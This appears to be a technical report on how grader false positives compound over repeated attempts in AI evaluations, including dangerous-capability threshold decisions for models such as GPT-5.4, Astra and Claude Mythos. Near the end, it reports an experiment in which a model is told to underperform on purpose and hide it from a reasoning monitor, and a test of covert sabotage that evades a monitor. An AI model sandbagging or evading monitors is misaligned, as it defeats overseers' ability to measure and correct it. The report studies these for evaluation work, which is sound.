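*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows how the correction behaves when a judge finds few positives. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide how often two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly matched 61 of the 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so the true positive rate t was 87.1% and the false positive rate f was 3.2%.

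For pairs of human reviewers, the judge reported matches in 6.0% of 19,901 comparisons. The correction reduced this to 3.4%, with an interval from 0 to 7.7%. If an agent's success rate had that interval, its pass@10 could be anywhere from 0 to 55%. The interval was wide despite the many comparisons because the false positive rate f was estimated from only three errors. For pairs of AI reviewers, the judge reported 20.7% and the correction gave 20.9%. The two figures are close because, with these error rates, false positives and missed matches cancel out when the true match rate is about 20%.

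Any raw rate below 3.2% would have given a negative estimate, which Kim and colleagues set to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a judge checking customer transactions for faults flagged none in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can't recover faults from a count of zero, whatever the judge's error rates.

A small t − f makes these problems worse, because the variance of the corrected score grows with 1/(t − f)². Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting t − f with an interval for each model before relying on any correction. On biology questions, one judge had a t − f of 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. When t − f differs this much, using the same calibration for both models can reverse their ranking. Reusing an old calibration for a new version of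 an agent carries the same risk.

Fiedler found a method called PPI++ more stable. PPI++ starts with the success rate among labelled attempts and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on all attempts and on the labelled ones. It doesn't divide by t − f, but it needs labelled attempts from the model under test.

### From one attempt to pass@k

Pass@k is calculated task by task, so the tester would have to correct each task's rate separately, and ten attempts per task are too few for that. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct attempts (t) and 5% of incorrect ones (f), and the agent can't do the task. If the grader accepts no attempts, the corrected rate is negative and the tester sets it to zero. One accepted attempt gives a corrected rate of 5.9% and a pass@10 of 45%, and two give a pass@10 of 86%. On average, the corrected pass@10 of an impossible task is still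 22%, compared with 40% before correction, because setting negative rates to zero removes the underestimates but keeps the overestimates.

There is a way round this if the grader recognises every success and f is the same on all tasks. The grader then rejects all k attempts at a task with probability (1−p)^k (1−f)^k. The second factor doesn't depend on the task, so

true pass@k = 1 − (1 − judged pass@k)/(1−f)^k

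On the benchmark where the agent succeeds on 50% of attempts at half the tasks and never completes the rest, judged pass@10 is 70.0% when f is 5%. The formula corrects this to 1 − 0.300/0.599, or 50%, which matches the true pass@10. Wang and colleagues' limit on inflation follows from the same equation.

The corrected score is too low if the grader misses some successes or if false positives cluster on a few tasks. A negative score is a sign of clustering. For large k, the formula divides by a very small number, so a slight error in f causes a large error in the result.

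Iyengar handles the general case by estimating how success rates vary across tasks instead of correcting each task alone. This requires a pilot study with correctness labels, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task. The model of difficulty can include a share of tasks that the agent never solves, and one version also lets t and f vary with difficulty. Neither version was best in every case, so Iyengar fits both to half the pilot attempts and keeps the one that better predicts the result for all the pilot attempts.

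### Reporting the curve, the reliability and the error rate

With the full curve of judged pass@k, rather than a single score, a tester who knows the false positive rate f can check how much of the rise false positives would produce. If a share U of all tasks has no pass so far, false positives alone would give a first pass to a share U × (1 − (1−f)^m) of all tasks over the next m attempts. On the benchmark in the first table, 30.3% of tasks have no pass after 50 attempts. If f is 1%, false positives would add 12 points over the next 50. The judged score rises by that much, from 69.7% to 81.7%, so the agent may not have solved any new tasks.

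Isolated false passes matter less when the score measures how reliably the agent succeeds. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of attempts. The average of Cover@τ over all values of τ equals pass@1. With ten attempts per task, Cover@0.2 requires at least two passes, so it has the same 8.6% floor as the two-pass rule when f is 5%. At τ = 0.5, the floor is below 0.01%. Like the two-pass rule, Cover@τ doesn't help on tasks where the grader accepts the same failure every time.

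The choice of τ can change which model looks best. Dragoi and colleagues used several methods to train a small model on algebra problems, then tested each version on integration. The version trained with GRPO led the one trained with KL-Cov by 66.0% to 62.0% of problems at τ = 0.2, but trailed it by 48.7% to 56.3% at τ = 0.8.

Pass^k also measures reliability, but successes scored as failures can lower it sharply. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of attempts at τ-bench's airline tasks and concluded that faulty and ambiguous tasks caused pass^5 to understate the agents' performance by nearly 50%. A tester who reports pass^k therefore needs to recheck rejected attempts as well as accepted ones.

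Testers should report f and its interval next to the score, along with the number of known failures used to estimate it and how they obtained those failures. "No false passes in 585 near misses from 200 tasks" supports a much stronger conclusion than "no false passes in 585 empty attempts". They should also report the total number of submissions per task and the number of passes that a recheck overturned. CAISI encourages testers to describe how they reviewed their records and to publish the records where possible. Outsiders had already used public SWE-bench records to work out how much a loophole in the benchmark had affected the leaderboard.

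## What compounding means for dangerous-capability thresholds

Leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. False passes on a dangerous-capability test can make a model appear to have reached the threshold when it hasn't.

A score alone is rarely enough to determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes two common thresholds for hacking ability. The first is significantly helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second is carrying out a whole attack alone. No agreed number defines "significantly", so developers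 weigh several tests together, and the Forum considers it unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a "canary threshold" that the company set on each of three hacking tests. GPT-5.4 reached all three, so OpenAI treated it as having "High" hacking ability. The company wasn't certain the model had this ability, but could no longer rule it out.

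Requiring all three also limits the effect of false passes. If a harmless model had an independent 30% chance of reaching each canary threshold by mistake, it would reach all three only 2.7% of the time. But a dangerous model with an independent 90% chance of reaching each would reach all three only 73% of the time.

OpenAI used similar reasoning for its next level, "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. The evidence included benchmarks and attacks on a real browser and operating system under expert supervision.

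### Why testers allow many attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again, so a model that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous. For this reason, government testers also run a model several times. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps per attempt. AISI's study of token budgets, described earlier, also counted a run as a success if any submission was correct.

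*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes that testers report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. A leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs on a challenge involving a misused cryptographic scheme. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224. On another challenge, which involved moving between computers on a network and exploiting a known vulnerability, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs. Those runs cost $40.18 each, partly because Irregular allowed ten times as many steps, so a success cost $965. Irregular argues that testers should treat a challenge as practically solved when a success is this affordable.

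Irregular gives special weight to the difference between no successes and a few, because a model that never succeeds may lack the ability altogether. False passes are most misleading here. If a model can't do a task, attempts cost $1 each and the grader accepts 2% of failures, the recorded cost is $50 per success, even though the model wouldn't succeed at any cost. On the cryptographic challenge, if the grader accepted 0.85% of failures, half the recorded successes would be false and the true cost per success would be $444, not $224.

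The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the attacker can tell which attempt worked. This is usually easy in hacking, because a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. It's harder with a laboratory protocol, which the attacker may have to try out.

Suppose each attempt costs c, the attacker screens attempts with an imperfect grader, and checking one accepted attempt costs v. The attacker then spends c + sv per attempt on average, where s is the share accepted, and finds a real success on a share tp of attempts. The expected cost is therefore

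(c + sv) / (tp)

With p = 1%, t = 100% and f = 5%, an attacker who pays $1 per attempt and can check results for free spends $100 on average to get one success. If each check costs $1,000 and the attacker checks only the attempts the judge passes, the average rises to $6,050. Without the judge, the attacker has to check every attempt and spends about $100,000. Pass@k describes the first attacker well but overstates the danger from attackers who have to pay for checks.

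Irregular accepts that its measure doesn't suit every attack. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off the route, the chance of success within a few tries may matter more than the cost.

### How the 2026 tests count attempts

Some AI developers already count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 practice, Anthropic reported pass@30 on capture-the-flag exercises and pass@5 on a long virology test. OpenAI reported pass@12 on capture-the-flag exercises, but often pass@1 on tests of AI research ability.

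The table covers three models from 2026. The GPT-5.4 entries come from its system card, the GPT-6 Astra entries from that model's card (OpenAI, 2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview entries from Anthropic's card.

| Model | Test | Attempts that count | What decides success | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Professional capture-the-flag exercises | pass@12 from 16 runs | Hidden flag | No number given |
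| GPT-5.4 | CVE-Bench, 34 web vulnerabilities | pass@1 over 3 runs | Specified effect on a server | No number given |
| GPT-5.4 | Simulated network attacks, 15 scenarios | Any success in 16 runs | Scenario's objective | No number given |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench, 41 flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | Combined progress over 5 runs | 16 automatically checked steps | No number given |
| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench, 262 programs to reverse-engineer | pass@1 and pass@4 | Six objectives per program | No number given |
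| GPT-6 Astra | Four biology troubleshooting tests | One score per test, with refusals counted as successes | Multiple-choice or written answers | 31% to 80%, based on experts' scores |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Two long virology tasks | Best score among several versions of the model | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Biological sequence design | Mean of 8 attempts | Automatic scoring against known results | 75th percentile and best of human participants |
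| Claude Mythos Preview | Speeding up a program | Best result | Measured speed | 300-fold, equivalent to 40 hours' human work |

OpenAI chose pass@1 for CVE-Bench because it wanted to measure consistency, which helps an attacker avoid detection. False passes don't accumulate under pass@1, but they do under the rule for simulated attacks, where one success in 16 runs is enough. If the grader accepted 2% of failures, a model with no ability would pass a scenario 28% of the time.

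That rule can also make models look more different than they are. If two models both complete a scenario in 5% of runs, each has a 56% chance of passing it, and there is a 49% chance that only one of them passes. GPT-5.4 failed a firewall-evasion scenario that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. OpenAI called the newer model's overall result a step down, but a difference on one scenario could come from luck, a real decline or a false pass.

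### Flags and judges

A model is very unlikely to guess a long hidden flag, so f is close to zero unless the flag leaks or the agent finds another way to get it. This matters for GPT-5.4's capture-the-flag score because, under the usual formula, one accepted run out of 16 gives 75% credit at pass@12.

A correct flag also doesn't show how the model got it. Agents found some Cybench flags online, for example. On one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a 2023 vulnerability. Astra failed to exploit it, but remembered a different vulnerability from 2024 and used that to run its own code on the target. OpenAI therefore suspects that familiarity with old vulnerabilities inflated Astra's perfect score.

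Whether this counts as a false pass depends on what the test is for. Astra didn't show the intended skill, but an attacker facing the same outdated software would have succeeded. ExploitGym, another test in the Astra card, credits an exploit only if the model retrieves a flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended vulnerability. The judge's check excludes shortcuts, but it may also reject attacks that would work in practice.

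Graders can err more easily on open-ended tasks. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions of Claude Mythos Preview and reported the best score for each test. The best score on one virology task was 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. If two equally capable versions had scores that varied with a standard deviation of 0.02, the higher score would be 0.011 too high on average, enough to account for the whole margin. The score on the other virology task was 0.94, which leaves less doubt. Anthropic also applied safeguards to the model without claiming to be certain that it had crossed the threshold.

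False positives can compound with human judges as well as automatic ones. In another Anthropic trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Even one plan that outside experts considered both credible and substantially improved by the model would have counted as a notable result. If the experts wrongly accepted 5% of inadequate plans, the chance of at least one false pass among ten such plans would be about 40%. In the actual trial, the experts accepted none.

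Anthropic used a stricter rule when experts rated the model's help with developing weapons. It counted the ratings as a sign of the more serious of its two biology thresholds only if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top grade. Suppose there were 15 experts, each with an independent 5% chance of giving that grade by mistake. At least one would do so 54% of the time, but the required five or more would do so only 0.06% of the time.

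### A test with 20 tasks

Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 20 tasks and a model crosses the line if it solves at least five. The model can't do any of them, but the grader accepts 2% of failed attempts, independently. The false-pass floor for each task is then 1 − 0.98^k. The chance of crossing the line is the chance of five or more false passes among 20 tasks:

| Attempts per task | Expected tasks falsely passed | Chance of crossing |
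|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 30% |
| 20 | 6.6 | 85% |

Making ten times as many attempts makes a false crossing thousands of times as likely. With one attempt per task, the judge would have to make five mistakes in only 20 verdicts, but with ten attempts the expected number of false passes is close to the cut-off. Reducing f to 0.2% brings the chance of a false crossing at ten attempts back to 0.004%.

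The result is different if the grader's errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose the grader accepts 20% of failures on two tasks and none on the other 18, so that f still averages 2%. The model can then falsely pass at most two tasks, so it can't reach five however many attempts it makes. If all the errors fall on one task, where f is 40%, the model can falsely pass only that task.

This protection disappears if the model can already do several of the tasks. The table gives the chance of crossing the threshold with ten attempts per task, assuming the model reliably solves some tasks and the faulty tasks are among those it can't do.

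| Tasks the model really solves | f = 2% on every other task | f = 20% on two tasks | f = 40% on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 85% | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Concentrated errors can easily push a model that is just below the cut-off over it, though here they can't make a model with no ability look dangerous. If the score is close to the cut-off, a tester who finds that a grader's mistakes come from only two tasks still needs to fix or remove those tasks.

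### Ruling danger out and showing that it exists

A false crossing can delay a harmless model and disrupt its users' work. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards, and warned that the extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Such delays and interruptions are worthwhile only if the model is dangerous.

A false crossing can also make later warnings less credible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of its Mythos models. A warning that turned out to rest on false passes would strengthen that kind of doubt, although these sceptics weren't objecting to grading errors.

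Failing to detect that a model has crossed a threshold may be much worse than a false alarm, because the developer could release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Testers who want to rule out danger therefore have good reason to accept somewhat inflated scores. If a model scores below the threshold even with ten attempts and a lenient grader, its true score is probably below it too.

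OpenAI deliberately accepts this kind of inflation in its biology tests. When a model refuses a question, the company counts the refusal as a success to get an upper limit on what the model could do. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% cut-off. Astra passed the cut-off on three of the four tests for High biological ability, but would have passed two if refusals had not counted as successes.

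The same method can distort trends. Astra refused more questions than earlier models, so some of its adjusted scores jumped. OpenAI attributes most of the increase to safety training, not greater ability. Someone comparing only the adjusted scores would see rapid progress in dangerous biology, even though much of the change was in the model's willingness to answer.

False passes can end a test's usefulness too early even when the test is meant to rule danger out, leaving the developer to rely on less objective evidence sooner than necessary. Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks in this way, reasoning that a model that failed them lacked abilities it would need to speed up research dramatically. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the human performance thresholds, so the tasks could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic then relied mainly on its experience of using the model, which it didn't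 consider close to replacing its researchers. In a small staff survey, one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic gave a similar reason for placing Claude Opus 5 below the AI research threshold in July 2026.

Inflated scores are harder to defend when testers want to show that a danger exists. They must then show that at least some successes are real, and a few accepted runs out of many attempts are weak evidence of that unless f is very low.

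Occasional grading errors are a less likely explanation for repeated successes than for a single one. Zero Energy, an AISI simulation of a hardened company network, required the model to recover one specific encoded password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Occasional grading errors could not plausibly produce these results. Even the three successes in ten runs on The Last Ones would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the model had no ability and the judge's false-positive rate, f, were 2%.

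However, repeated runs can't reveal a fault that affects all of them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a faulty router setting let the models reach Zero Energy's internal services without first breaking into its outer machines. The successes were real, but they came from a better starting position than AISI intended, and more runs would have produced more successes from that same position.

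### Why a low score can be more informative than a high one

The table compares the model that can do none of the 20 tasks with a dangerous model that can do six of them, succeeding at each on 20% of attempts. The grader recognises 80% of successes and accepts 2% of failures. The last two columns show the results if an accurate recheck removes every false pass.

| Attempts per task | Harmless model crosses | Dangerous model crosses | Harmless model, after recheck | Dangerous model, after recheck |
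|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 30% | 98% | 0% | 72% |
| 20 | 85% | over 99.9% | 0% | 99% |

With one attempt per task, the test is almost useless because the dangerous model nearly always scores below the line. With ten attempts, a score below the line is strong evidence of safety, but a score above it is only weak evidence of danger. If a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is the dangerous one, a score below the line lowers that chance to 0.3%, while a score above it raises the chance only to 27%.

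False passes can only raise a score, so if an inflated score is still below the threshold, developers can use it to rule out the dangerous capability.

Missed successes can make a capable model appear to fail every attempt. If the grader recognises only 10% of successes, a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 82% chance of finishing ten attempts without a recognised success. More attempts would make up for random misses, but not for a grader that always rejects a particular kind of valid attack.

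A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model isn't trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to hide its abilities. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would fail deliberately without being told to, but if it did, the grader couldn't tell those failures from real ones on any attempt.

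### Rechecking results near the cut-off

Rechecking helps with both kinds of mistake if testers use the model's score to choose which attempts to recheck. They should check the passes of a model just above the line and look for missed successes among the rejected attempts of a model just below it. A model that passes exactly five of the 20 tasks falls below the line if one pass proves false, but a model that passes 15 falls below it only if at least 11 passes prove false.

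With ten attempts per task, a person would have to recheck only about four of the harmless model's 200 attempts in the example, and with twenty, about eight of 400. At ten attempts, removing false passes leaves the dangerous model below the threshold 28% of the time (see table), because some of those passes had helped it reach the threshold. If the recheck is accurate, using twenty attempts per task reduces this to about 1% and still keeps the harmless model below the threshold.

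In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public one. OpenAI asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. OpenAI would have overstated what Astra had shown at that point if it had counted the first success without inspecting it, but it would have missed a real ability if it had simply discarded the result.

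OpenAI also improved the grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities, because the public version couldn't reliably trace each vulnerability to the right source files. In the new method, a second agent reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing those files stops the attack. This gives the reviewer evidence beyond the attacking model's own account.

### When a simulated defender fails to notice

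Some tests count an attempt as successful only if a simulated defender doesn't detect it. In one OpenAI test, Astra had to complete an ordinary coding task while secretly sabotaging a copy of the company's systems. A program checked whether the sabotage had worked, and a separate monitor decided whether Astra's behaviour looked suspicious. An attempt counted as evading the monitor if the sabotage worked and the monitor didn't flag it.

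A miss by this monitor is a real success for the agent against that particular defender, not a grading error, so the miss rate depends on both the agent's stealth and the monitor's weakness. Astra evaded a monitor that could read only its reasoning far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it almost never evaded a monitor that was designed for the test and could also see its actions. The miss rate is therefore a poor guide to Astra's chances against a different defender.

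Grading errors can still occur if the tester is wrong about whether there was anything to notice. OpenAI reviewed the monitor's misses in a separate test of whether Astra had obtained the necessary consent, and found that most were disagreements with the grader, not hidden reasoning. Some arose because approval came later in the conversation, where the monitor couldn't see it.

Counting an attack as successful if any of many attempts succeeds undetected also assumes that being caught has no consequences. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of an undetected success and a 20% chance of detection, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance of at least one undetected success in ten attempts is 18.3%. If the first detection ends the attack, the chance of succeeding before then is 8.3%. With unlimited attempts it rises only to 9.1%, which is u/(u + d), where u is the chance of an undetected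 success on each attempt and d is the chance of detection. Irregular's cost measure is unsuitable for attacks that end when they are detected.

Most tests are still far from this situation. AISI's earlier simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. Results on stealth can also differ from results on other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% success in simulated network attacks but 52% in evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

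### Has compounding changed a decision?

No published threshold decision is known to have changed because false passes accumulated over several attempts. Such a change is less likely because developers use several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical rested partly on attacks that experts had examined, so it would still stand if some benchmark passes proved false. Anthropic didn't use the scores from its AI research tasks to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the relevant threshold.

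A few mistaken verdicts from a judge matter more when the decision about a capability threshold is close. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but considered this much less clear than for earlier models.

The GPT-5.4 decision depended most directly on test scores, since the model had to reach the canary threshold on three tests. OpenAI published which simulated attack scenarios the model passed, but not how many of the 16 runs succeeded in each. A scenario with one success and a scenario with 16 both appear as a pass, although a single grading error could explain only the first.
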